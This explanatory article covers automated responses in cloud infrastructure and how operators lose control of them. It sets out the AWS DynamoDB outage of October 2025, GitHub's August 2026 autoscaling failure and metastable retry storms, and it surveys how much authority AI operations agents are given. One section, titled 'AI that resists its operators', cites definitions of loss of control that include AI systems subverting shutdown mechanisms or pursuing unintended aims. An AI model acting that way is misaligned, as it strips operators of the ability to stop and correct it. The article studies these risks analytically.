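# Automated responses in AI-run infrastructure and how operators lose control of them

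## What is an automated response, and when is an operator in control of it?

An automated response is an action that software takes when a specified condition is met, without a person approving that particular instance. Cloud platforms, power grids, financial exchanges and corporate security centres depend on these responses. A program detects a problem (a machine has stopped responding, a line carries too much current, a laptop has begun encrypting its own files) and acts on it, usually within seconds. The operators, who are the people or teams responsible for keeping the system safe and working, often learn of the action afterwards from telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts that a system produces about its own state).

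Most of these actions are correct, and nobody thinks about them. In the rest, every routine runs as written, but the result is something no operator chose.

### The response loop

A website might run on ten servers, with a program called a load balancer spreading visitors' requests over them. Every ten seconds, the load balancer sends each server a short test request, called a health check. When a server fails to answer three checks in a row, the load balancer stops sending visitors to it. The missed checks are the telemetry, "three in a row" is the condition, and removal from service is the action. The action affects the next round of telemetry, because the nine remaining servers each carry about 11 percent more load.

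*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circuit in general terms, as a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. It counts measuring the effects of the last intervention as part of sensing, and says that sensing only ever gives a partial picture. In the server example, three missed checks may mean that the server has crashed, that the network in between has failed, or that the server is running but too busy to answer. The rule removes the server in every case. This is the right response to a crash, but removing a busy server makes the other nine busier.

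An action can also relieve the symptoms and leave the fault in place. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, gives the example of a payment service whose new release never clears a store of temporary data. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout pages retry, which adds traffic. Restarting the affected component may reduce the delays for a while, but only returning to the earlier release removes the cause.

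Operators build several tools on this loop. A playbook, or runbook, is a written procedure for a known kind of incident, and an automated playbook is one whose steps software carries out. Failover automatically moves work from a component that looks faulty to another. Autoscaling adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls. Automated security containment cuts a suspect machine or account off from the network before an analyst has confirmed an attack. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, applies the loop almost everywhere. Its controllers continuously compare the state that engineers have declared with the state they measure, and act to correct any difference.

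One reason to automate responses is speed, because a busy service can fail many thousands of requests in the time an engineer needs to wake up and open a laptop. The other is scale. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write that the telemetry, tickets and procedures around modern networks have grown faster than the teams that maintain them, and they point to the number of tools, the pace of change and the volume of interruptions. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that, according to the president of NeuBird AI, some customers were getting millions of alerts a day and one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. He was promoting his company's AI agent for this work, on a channel that was a paid media partner of the conference, so the figures deserve some caution, but they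 are consistent with the trend Bilal and colleagues describe.

### Scripts, trained policies and agents

In a scripted response, such as the health-check rule, people write both the condition and the action in advance. An operator can read the script, and the same telemetry always produces the same action.

In a learned response, a trained model selects the action. Suppose the engineers replace the "three missed checks" rule with a model trained on years of records about failing servers. It takes in temperatures, disk errors and memory use, and outputs "leave alone", "restart" or "move the work elsewhere". The engineers chose those three actions, but training produced the link between a certain pattern of disk errors and a restart. That link is stored as numbers that no operator can read as a rule. Such systems can work quite well. Zhao and colleagues single out Narya, which predicts failures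 affecting virtual machines and acts before they happen, because a fifteen-month comparison of outcomes in production supports it. They attribute the strength of that evidence to the narrow range of actions Narya may take.

An AI agent is a language model that reads system data, plans, and acts through tools over many steps. Unlike the other two, it chooses its own path through an investigation. A fixed pipeline, as Zhao and colleagues put it, follows the same route for every incident, whereas an agent that has found slow responses can then query individual requests, inspect a recent software change, or stop and call a person. An agent can also take a much wider range of actions. According to Microsoft, whose Azure SRE Agent does this work on its cloud platform, the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, and it can run any command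 that a person could run through Azure's command-line tool.

Real systems mix the three. COLA, one of the systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, groups related alerts by plain correlation and passes only the ambiguous pairs to a language model. Other systems use a language model to write detection rules, then apply them with a program that needs less compute. Such a rule runs like a script, though no person wrote it. Whether it counts as scripted depends on whether somebody read and adopted it, which will vary between teams.

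### How far agents may act

Zhao and colleagues grade systems by authority, which they define as the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. At L0, software only scores data that someone supplies. At L1 it gives advice, and at L2 it chooses its own queries but changes nothing. At L3 it carries out an action that a person has approved, and at L4 it carries out pre-approved, reversible actions by itself. They audited 22 systems based on language models, grading each by what its developers had tested rather than what its design might permit. Fourteen were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. The evidence for the two L4 systems is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents for Nissist, and benchmarks for STRATUS. Neither has a controlled comparison from a live system.

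That audit covers the research literature, and commercial products already permit more. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the Azure SRE Agent describes two modes. In Review, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. The agent-wide setting defaults to Review, but it applies only where an incident response plan has no mode of its own. These plans, which govern how the agent handles given types of incident, default to Autonomous, so an operator who accepts the defaults may get less supervision than Microsoft advises. Even in Review, the agent asks for approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. It can send emails, post to chat and query outside data sources without approval.

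Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has been somewhat more conservative, at least in the products it showed in mid-2026. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an agent that starts automatically when an alarm goes off, reads firewall logs and recent configuration changes, finds the likely cause, and presents a plan for people to review. AWS Continuum, a service that fixes security flaws in code, begins in a learning mode that requires human sign-off, but teams can later let it apply defined fixes by itself, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*. Microsoft similarly recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it handle the patterns that people consistently approve.

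It is hard to say how many organisations have made that switch, because the available statements come mostly from vendors and analysts. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, Katie Norton of the research firm IDC placed agents that find and fix security flaws "probably in the early adopter/early majority stage". ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reporting from an AWS conference in December 2026, says most organisations still check each step an agent takes. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained customers' reluctance there by saying that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 repetitions leaves about a 35 percent chance of success. The exact figure is nearer 37 percent, and it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches one. Garman was introducing a product meant to solve the problem, but the calculation does show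 why an agent that is right almost every time can remain unattractive for long unattended work.

Bilal and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the research side. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for agents that make changes.

### What operator control consists of

An operator controls a system to the extent that they can see what it is doing, predict what it will do, stop or redirect it in time, and undo its effects.

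In the ten-server example, an operator can see what the rule did only if a record names the removed server and the reason. To predict what the rule will do, the operator must know beforehand that it may go on to remove a second and a third server, and whether anything caps the number. The operator may not be able to stop it in time, because three missed checks take only about half a minute, and the next removal may come before they finish reading the alert about the first. They can undo the removal of a healthy server with one command, but that doesn't recover the purchases customers abandoned in the meantime.

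Chin and colleagues say that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals", meaning to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway and to achieve them reliably. This requires the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to handle changes in the environment, and subgoals that do not conflict with the main goal. In their example, someone uses a thermostat to keep an office within two degrees of 20 °C. The heating must be strong enough for a blizzard, and the thermostat must measure often enough, since one that took a reading once a year would fail with any heater. If these requirements are met, the person is in control of the temperature without deciding when the heating comes on.

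The two definitions overlap a good deal. Seeing corresponds to sensing, and stopping to intervention. Prediction corresponds to a requirement that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. Chin and colleagues have no separate category for undoing, which would count as an intervention.

The two definitions give different results for a team whose automation has kept a site running for two years but who could not halt it if they tried. This team is in control under the goal-based definition, since it reliably gets what it wants, but has good results and weak control under the four-part definition. The four-part definition is more useful for running infrastructure because a team can test it on any ordinary day, whereas reliability takes a long record to establish, and Chin and colleagues deliberately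 leave the required level to context. However, their definition covers a problem that the four-part one misses, since an operator with perfect visibility and a working off switch still cannot keep the site up without spare servers.

Two of their distinctions apply here. The first is that control is always relative to somebody. During a cloud outage, the provider's engineers may have all the controls while the customers' operators can only watch. The second is that what a system can do differs from what it will do in practice. If an off switch needs a manager's signature, it can stop the system in principle, but it won't while the manager is asleep.

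### Actions that nobody chose

An unchosen action is an action, or a combined effect of several actions, that no person selected for the situation in which it occurred. This definition covers three different cases.

In the mildest case, people chose the rule but did not decide on the particular action. For example, a load balancer removes a crashed server at night, and the engineer who wrote the rule would have done the same.

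In the second case, people chose each rule but not the combined effect of the rules. Suppose traffic is heavy and one of ten servers is too busy to answer the load balancer's checks. The load balancer removes it, the remaining nine take over its share, another falls behind, and the removals continue until the site has no servers left. Each removal followed the rule, but nobody decided to shut down the site. The AWS disruption of October 2025 involved this kind of combination on a far larger scale.

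In the third case, a model selects the action and nobody has written a rule for it. For example, a trained policy restarts a machine in response to a pattern of readings that no engineer described, or an agent in autonomous mode restarts a service when it could have added capacity instead. People chose the model, its permissions and its goal, but the link from this situation to this action came from training or from the agent's own planning.

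Approval changes how an action is classified, because an administrator who clicks "Approve" on a proposed restart has selected that action for that situation, even if they looked at it only briefly. An operator may also watch an agent for some weeks and then let it handle familiar patterns on its own. This practice falls between the first case and the third, because the operator has endorsed a class of actions by example without writing down its limits.

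A fuse is a good test of whether this definition is too broad. It is a strip of metal that melts when too much current runs through it, breaking the circuit. No person decides on that occasion, so a blown fuse is an unchosen action of the first kind, but hardly anyone would call it a loss of control. It does fail one of the four parts, since nobody can stop a fuse in the instant before it melts. But the householder can see that it has blown, could have predicted it from the rating printed on the side, and can undo it by fitting another. The effect also doesn't spread, because disconnecting the kettle removes its demand for current, whereas removing a server leaves the other nine to handle its visitors.

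A modern data centre could not run without many actions that no operator chose, and such an action is not a fault in itself. These actions threaten operator control when they happen too fast to stop and are also unpredictable, irreversible, or able to exceed their bounds.

### AI that resists its operators

In discussions of AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to something more dramatic. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from governments, researchers and legislators and found no agreement among them. Several describe advanced AI that operates outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broader definition, which covers systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms and systems that behave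 contrary to their programming. Even the second part of that definition would not cover the vanishing web servers, because the software did what its programming required.

Stix and colleagues sort possible events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The lowest of their three degrees, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. Most operational incidents would fall there, if they belong on the scale at all. Stix and colleagues also separate misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to continue occasionally even if someone solved the alignment problem.

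None of the three cases of unchosen action requires the software to be misaligned or to have any aim. Chin and colleagues argue more broadly that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if disturbances arrive faster than people can handle them. An agent that misdiagnoses a problem can restart the wrong database and cause payments to fail, even if it reports the restart accurately and halts as soon as someone tells it to.

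## How can rules that work as written cause an outage nobody chose?

The AWS disruption of 19 and 20 October 2025 is a good case because Amazon published the sequence of events in some detail, and the routines it describes are all scripted responses. The disruption began at 11:48 PM Pacific time in the Northern Virginia region and lasted until 2:20 PM the next day. According to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites went down.

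The main source is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, filled several gaps in a conference talk, and Kazuya posted a machine-generated transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All AWS times below are Pacific.

### The Planner and the three Enactors

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that stores data for customers and for many of Amazon's own services. Its name in a given region is called the regional endpoint. A program can connect to DynamoDB only after looking up that name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and getting back a numerical address. Each endpoint has hundreds of load balancers behind it, and their capacity changes constantly, so AWS uses software to keep the DNS entries up to date.

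Two kinds of program share the job. The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists the load balancers for each endpoint, with a weight that sets each balancer's share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in three Availability Zones (separate groups of data centres within a region). All three do the same work, so updates continue if one fails.

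An Enactor must lock an endpoint before changing it. If another Enactor already holds the lock, it waits and tries again. Each endpoint has its own lock because Howard's team judged that using one lock for several endpoints would complicate the system too much.

An Enactor applies a plan by building a complete new set of records and then moving a pointer from the old set to the new one. Older sets stay for a while so that an operator can move the pointer back if a plan turns out to be bad. Keeping them forever would eventually use up the available records, so the Enactor finishes by running a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.

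### How the addresses disappeared

Shortly before 11:48 PM, one Enactor fell behind. AWS's summary mentions only unusually high delays, and Gergely listed their cause among the things the summary left unexplained. Howard later said that this Enactor had failed to get a lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and that waiting after each attempt put it further behind. The plan numbers used below are made up, as they were on Howard's slides.

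1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts working through the endpoints. It makes this check once, at the start.
2. While the slow Enactor waits for locks, the Planner writes many newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor picks up plan 145, applies it to every endpoint, and starts its clean-up.
4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor gets the lock on the regional endpoint and applies plan 110, overwriting plan 145.
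5. The clean-up deletes plan 110, because it is many generations older than plan 145. Plan 110 is now the plan in force, so every address of the regional endpoint goes with it.

From then on, anyone who looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got no error message and no address.

Plan 110 was newer than the plan in force when the slow Enactor checked, but that was no longer true when the Enactor acted. Programmers call this a time-of-check error, in which a routine checks a fact and acts on it after it has stopped being true. Checking immediately before each change would have caught it.

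The deletion needed a second mechanism, colliding routines, in which two routines change the same thing, each correctly by its own rule, and together do damage that neither would do alone. Howard's team had expected that an older plan might sometimes overwrite a newer one. Without the clean-up, this would have left addresses somewhat outdated until the next update. The clean-up would have removed a plan that nothing was using if the overwriting had not happened. Its rule used a plan's age to judge whether it was out of use, which was safe only as long as very old plans never came back into force.

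muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the collision in a formal model, a mathematical description of a system whose possible sequences of steps a computer can search. The model has one planner and two enactors. In the first version, an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted action, and no sequence deleted the plan in force. Once muratbuffalo split this into three steps, so that one enactor could act between two steps of the other, the deletion appeared. The model rests on public accounts and not on Amazon's code, so it can't confirm the details. It does show that the steps Amazon describes are enough to produce the result, with no crash or hardware fault.

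Each routine worked as written, in that it did what its code specified, and nobody had written code to empty the directory. That is a fairly low standard. AWS calls the whole thing a latent defect, and many engineers would call it a mistake to check only once in a process that can stall.

### Why the automation could not repair the damage

The Planner was still writing plans and all three Enactors were still running, so the next update should have filled the gap, but a feature meant for recovery prevented this. Howard said the event would otherwise have been very large but short.

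AWS keeps a rollback pointer alongside the main pointer to record the plan that was in force before the latest one. Every update moves both pointers in a single transaction, so either both move or neither does. After the deletion, the plan in force no longer existed, so each new update tried to set the rollback pointer to nothing. Because the code could not handle this, the transaction failed and the new plan was not applied, even though nothing was wrong with it.

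Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), lists five features that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the rollback pointer. AWS had built all five to make the system more reliable.

The rollback pointer was built for a different failure, a bad new plan, and its designers assumed there would be an earlier plan to go back to. More generally, a safeguard covers the failure its designers had in mind, and a similar failure gets past it or turns it into an obstacle.

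The AWS Support Center, where customers open and read support cases, had the same kind of problem that night. When Northern Virginia failed, the Support Center moved to another region as designed. It also depends on a subsystem that supplies data about customers' accounts, which it is designed to bypass when a request is unsuccessful. That night, the subsystem returned invalid data, which did not trigger the bypass. The Support Center shut out legitimate customers, many of whom had problems to report, until 2:40 AM. A bypass for invalid data is harder to build than one for failed requests because the software first has to recognise that the data is wrong.

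### Healthy load balancers that failed their checks

DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 AM, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, could not start new ones because the system that tracks its physical servers had failed under a backlog of work. Launches began to succeed again at about 5:28 AM. By then, a different system had a long queue of network settings to deliver, so a new machine could run for some time before it could communicate with anything.

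This delay caused false failures in the health checks of the Network Load Balancer, AWS's load-balancing service for customers. The health-check system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even though the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. The next check often passed, so the system repeatedly removed capacity from DNS and put it back.

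This switching added load to the health-check system and slowed it down. Late results triggered a stronger response, an automatic failover that takes a load balancer's capacity in an entire Availability Zone out of use. Customers whose remaining capacity could not carry their traffic got connection errors.

The mechanism here is a false symptom, a condition that is present and triggers the response but is not caused by the fault the response was meant to fix. A failed check was supposed to indicate a broken load balancer or target, but that morning it often meant that network settings had not yet arrived. Removing capacity did nothing to deliver them faster. Unlike with a stale premise, checking again immediately before acting would not have helped, because the second check could have failed for the same reason.

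### Repairs that needed what the outage had taken away

Redshift is an AWS service for analysing large datasets on clusters of machines. Each machine needs credentials, which expire unless Redshift refreshes them. During the outage some credentials expired, and Redshift's automation responded as usual by starting to replace the machines.

The replacements had to come from EC2, which was having trouble launching new machines. The replacement workflows stalled and left the clusters in a state called "modifying", which according to AWS made them unavailable. Clusters in this state can't process queries, so the attempted repair was keeping customers from their data. Replacement machines began to launch at 2:46 PM, and operators finished restoring the affected clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the event and more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

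This is an example of a missing resource, where a response relies on something that the same incident has made unavailable. Replacing a machine is sensible when one machine has a problem and EC2 is working. An engineer who knew that EC2 was failing would probably not have ordered a replacement, but the rule did not check whether EC2 was working.

Howard said operators had practised for a stalled DNS system, but their recovery tools relied on a working Enactor, and the Enactors had failed.

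At Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, two of the mechanisms combined. From 7:04 AM, health checks that falsely indicated faults triggered the termination of machines used by Lambda's internal systems. Lambda could not replace them because EC2 launches were still impaired, and part of the service ran short of capacity until 11:27 AM. If launches had been working normally, the mistaken terminations would probably have done little harm, because new machines would have arrived soon.

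### Where people made choices

The harmful steps described so far were all automatic, but they followed from choices people had made, sometimes years earlier: to run three Enactors, to check a plan's age only once, and to treat a failed health check as grounds for removal. During the event, people intervened after these steps had happened, and much of what they did was stop automated responses or hold back work.

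| Time on 20 October | What engineers did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| By 1:15 AM | Applied temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired key tools | The usual recovery tools depended on the Enactors |
| By 2:25 AM | Restored the DNS records | No Enactor could apply a new plan |
| 5:38 AM | Finished switching off the DNS automation in all regions | The same race could have occurred anywhere |
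| 6:45 AM | Stopped Redshift's backlog of replacements from growing | EC2 could not supply the machines |
| 9:36 AM | Switched off automatic failover for Network Load Balancers | It was removing healthy capacity |
| 2:09 PM | Switched failover back on | EC2 had recovered |

Lambda's engineers had too few machines for all the work, so they held back background jobs to let requests with someone waiting for an answer go first. This also harmed the customers whose jobs had to wait, but the engineers chose it for that situation and knew roughly how much harm it would do.

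The DynamoDB team identified DNS as the source at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the addresses vanished. Hundreds of alarms had gone off for that team alone, and finding the one that pointed directly at the cause took 15 minutes. The plans also had long machine-generated identifiers instead of numbers such as 110 and 145. Howard called this technically the right decision, but it slowed down tired people trying to work out which plan had replaced which.

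The gap was longer in the load-balancer failover. Customers started to see connection errors at 5:30 AM, AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched failover off at 9:36. AWS does not explain why it took 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection to do this. The engineers presumably spent some of that time confirming that the checks were wrong and the load balancers were fine, because switching off failover while load balancers were really failing would have made things worse. Once failover was off, all the healthy capacity could return and the connection errors stopped.

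Switching off the DNS automation was a relatively easy decision because the existing entries stay in place when the Planner and Enactors stop, and customers can keep using them. The main drawback is that AWS can't bring new capacity into use in the normal way, but Howard said the team plans capacity weeks or months ahead. Switching off failover carried more risk. For about four and a half hours, a load balancer that had actually failed would have stayed in service, though AWS reports no harm from this.

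### What Amazon changed

Amazon kept the DNS automation off until it had fixed the race condition and added protections against applying incorrect plans. According to Howard, the team had validated a fix by 22 October, deployed it to the first region on 24 October, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single Network Load Balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. This limits the damage when a healthy server fails a check, though it does not make the checks more accurate. AWS also promised a new set of tests of how the server-tracking system recovers, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

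The published list of changes includes nothing specific to Redshift, whose clusters took the longest to recover. For the Support Center, AWS says only that at 2:58 AM it took further steps to prevent a recurrence. There may well be other fixes, since the company said it was still working through the event, but outsiders can't tell whether Redshift would now check that replacements are available before it starts replacing machines.

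Howard said in his talk that most new DNS plans came from routine capacity additions and traffic shifts that his team found could have waited for hours. If the Planner had produced fewer plans, the race would never have surfaced. The team could send routine changes through a slow lane and keep a fast lane for emergencies. But operators would then rarely use the fast lane, and could be less sure that it would work when they needed it. Howard presented this as an open trade-off.

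### GitHub's autoscaling failure of August 2026

The five mechanisms above (stale premise, colliding routines, false symptom, missing resource, and a safeguard built for a different failure) all come from one very large event. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has broad and significant customer impact, and its list has 18 entries since 2011. Smaller incidents and near misses mostly stay private, so outsiders can't tell how common each mechanism is. Gergely asked whether an Enactor had ever fallen so far behind before, but Amazon's summary doesn't cover this. A case from another company gives some idea of whether the list is useful elsewhere.

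On 17 August 2026, GitHub, a widely used site where developers store and build software, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), traffic reached a new peak, and a sidecar in one data centre did not scale up with it. A sidecar is a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic.

GitHub had an autoscaling policy, but it monitored the main service and not the sidecar's limits, according to GitHub's analysis, which Hochstein quotes in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Surfing Complexity, 2026). When the sidecar reached the maximum number of requests it could handle at once, the policy added no capacity. Requests backed up, four load-balancer nodes hit their own limits, and the login checks that many GitHub services share began to fail. Error rates peaked at about 20 percent for web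 pages and APIs and about 50 percent for some downloads, according to Pulsetic's copy of GitHub's status reports, *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026).

GitHub's gateways made the outage worse by automatically retrying failed requests, which further overloaded the load balancers. A bug in VS Code, a popular code editor, also caused trouble for one login service by raising its traffic from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000.

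The autoscaling failure is best classed as a safeguard built for a different failure. The policy protected against the main service running out of capacity, but the sidecar ran out instead. This is nearly the reverse of a false symptom, because a real overload produced no symptom in what the policy monitored. Unlike in the AWS cases, the first harm came from a response that did not happen. The retries and the overload they jointly produced are unchosen actions, but the missing capacity strictly is not, since the autoscaler took no action.

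GitHub's analysis calls the policy misconfigured, but its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that neither of August's two big outages "was caused by a code or configuration change". Both can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time and nobody changed it that day. Monthly commits (the changes that developers save to GitHub) had roughly doubled since April, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion, so a gap in the policy that was harmless in spring could matter by August. The race condition at AWS also existed before the night it caused damage.

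As at AWS, engineers stepped in after the automation had failed. They moved some traffic to another data centre, reduced the gateways' retries and blocked the login requests that were triggering more retries. They also stopped the load-balancer processes on the four saturated nodes, which helped bring about a broad and immediate recovery, according to GitHub's monthly availability report (2026). Removing load-balancer capacity had caused errors for AWS's customers ten months earlier, but at GitHub it reduced errors after engineers had traced the fault to those particular nodes.

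The other big outage, on 6 August, involved something much like a stale premise. A bug caused GitHub to hand out jobs it had already revoked, and the machines that received them kept retrying instead of picking up valid work.

GitHub has since promised to correct its autoscaling policies to account for sidecars, and to review its retry limits. Hochstein does not object to such fixes, but he thinks companies spend too much effort on preventing a repeat of the last incident and too little on getting better at handling new ones. AWS's experience with alarms partly supports his view. Howard said adding an alarm is a very common remedy after an incident, and by October 2025 his team had so many that the useful one got lost among them.

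## What happens when automated responses react to their own effects or to each other?

GitHub's retries in August 2026 are an example of a response that adds to the condition that triggers it. Such a response makes an outage worse while the original fault lasts and, in serious cases, keeps the outage going after the fault is gone, so repairing the fault doesn't restore the service.

### Metastable failure

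*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls the serious case a metastable failure. The service starts in a vulnerable state, where it handles its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of visitors or a bad software release, then causes an overload, and a feedback loop sustains it after the trigger has ended.

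Operators run services in the vulnerable state on purpose, because it is much cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) handling 90 percent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database and time out. The cache refills only from successful answers, so it stays empty.

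On his blog, Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues, but he thought it overstated its novelty because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

### A service that cannot recover from a short fault

Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A client that gets no answer within five seconds gives up and sends the request once more. The server then stops for 20 seconds, and 5,600 requests queue up.

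When the server restarts, it takes the requests in order, so a new request waits almost 19 seconds. By then its sender has given up and sent a second copy, but the server still processes the first. Because every new request now arrives twice, the load is 560 requests a second. The server can process only 300, so the queue grows by 260 every second, although the fault is over and demand is the same as before. Without retries, the queue would have shrunk by 20 a second and cleared in under five minutes.

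For the service to recover, twice the new demand must be less than 300, so new demand must fall below 150. Once the queue is short enough for answers to arrive in time, the retries stop and demand can safely return to 280. At 280 requests a second, this service can either work normally or fail indefinitely, depending on what happened earlier.

Huang and colleagues' general formula for this threshold divides normal capacity by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and by the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. Here the threshold is 300 / (2 × 1) = 150. The table applies the formula to other retry rules.

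| Retry rule | Highest load at 280 new requests a second | New demand must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 280 | 300 |
| Retries capped at 5% of new requests | 294 | 286 |
| Retries capped at 10% of new requests | 308 | 273 |
| One retry per request | 560 | 150 |
| Two retries per request | 840 | 100 |
| No limit | Keeps growing | No safe level |

The calculation assumes that every request times out during the overload, that every failed request is retried exactly once, that an abandoned request takes the server as much work as a live one, and that demand and capacity stay fixed. A retry limit removes only the assumption about how many failed requests are retried, and it has to be strict. One retry per request is enough to sustain the failure, and even a cap of 10 percent leaves this service slightly overloaded. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Characterizing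 Metastable Faults and Failures* that limiting the number of retries does not eliminate the problem.

They simulated a similar server, which could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. It recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog grew without limit. Making clients wait longer before each successive retry prevented this failure but slowed answers. They preferred having the server handle original requests before retries. In the example above, the server would then answer all 280 new requests in time and have capacity for 20 old ones, so the assumption that everything times out would no longer hold.

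In real systems, some users give up, which helps. But the basic result doesn't depend on one simulator. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) includes a simulated retry storm in which the queue is still full 600 seconds after the load has fallen.

### How often this happens

The examples in the original paper were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so Huang and colleagues looked for others. According to Huang's slides for the paper (2022), they searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. That is only about 3 or 4 percent, but these failures tend to be severe. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

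Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. Engineers recovered from more than half of the 21 by cutting the load, for example by refusing some requests. Companies publish reports mainly about bad incidents, and many of the reports omitted details, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgment and marked several cases as only plausible. The count is evidence that the pattern recurs across companies, but it is a poor measure of how often it occurs.

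They also describe a failure at Twitter in much more detail, from inside the company. During a load test on a busy day, queues lengthened and filled memory. The software then spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory it no longer needed), which slowed jobs and lengthened the queues further. Success rates stayed below target for many minutes, until a restart. Here the loop reduced the service's capacity, so a limit on retries would not have been enough.

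Metastable failures make it harder for operators to undo an effect. Engineers naturally try to find and reverse whatever set off an outage, perhaps by withdrawing a new release. This works if they do it before the feedback has grown too strong. After that, they have to break the feedback loop itself, often without knowing how far they must reduce the load.

### The EC2 lease manager

AWS engineers had to do this in October 2025, after they had repaired DynamoDB's missing addresses. The DropletWorkflow Manager, which tracks EC2's physical servers, failed under a backlog that morning. It gives each server a lease, a time-limited registration that it must renew by checking the server's state every few minutes. EC2 won't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

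These checks depend on DynamoDB. While it was unreachable, leases across the region gradually expired, though virtual machines that were already running continued to work. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager began re-establishing the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, where the manager was busy but made no progress.

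AWS doesn't give the numbers, but invented ones show how this can happen. Say the manager can complete 1,000 leases a minute, and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 4,000 servers need leases at once, they all have them within four minutes. If 20,000 need them and the manager divides its effort evenly, each attempt would take 20 minutes, so they all expire after five minutes and start again. The manager could have served all 20,000 in batches.

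The engineers had no procedure for recovering from this and worked carefully to avoid further damage. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 AM they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected manager machines, which emptied the queues and let new attempts finish in time. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease. The collapse had lasted just over three hours, longer than the DynamoDB fault that triggered it.

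The case fits the three-part account well. The DynamoDB outage was the trigger, and the expired attempts formed the loop. The vulnerable state was less visible than in the retry example, because the manager had no trouble renewing leases on an ordinary day. It was vulnerable because of the number of leases it would have to establish at once if they all lapsed. The restrictions on new launches also meant that customers continued to get "request limit exceeded" errors after leases had recovered, and engineers began relaxing the limits only at 11:23 AM.

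### DynamoDB in September 2015

DynamoDB itself had collapsed in a similar way ten years earlier. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts in the US-East Region*, the storage servers that held customers' data regularly requested a list of the parts assigned to them from an internal metadata service. If a server got no response in time, it retried and stopped accepting customers' requests until it got one. This precaution makes sense for a single server, which might otherwise act on an outdated assignment.

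Over the preceding months, customers had adopted a feature that let them look up data in additional ways. This made the lists of assignments much longer, and some took nearly the full time limit to process. AWS was not monitoring their size closely enough to notice.

At 2:19 AM on 20 September, a brief network disruption caused many storage servers to request their lists at once. The metadata service slowed down and answered too late, so the servers withdrew and retried. The extra load then delayed answers to servers that the network disruption had not affected, and many of these withdrew too. By 2:37 AM the error rate was far above anything in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55 percent.

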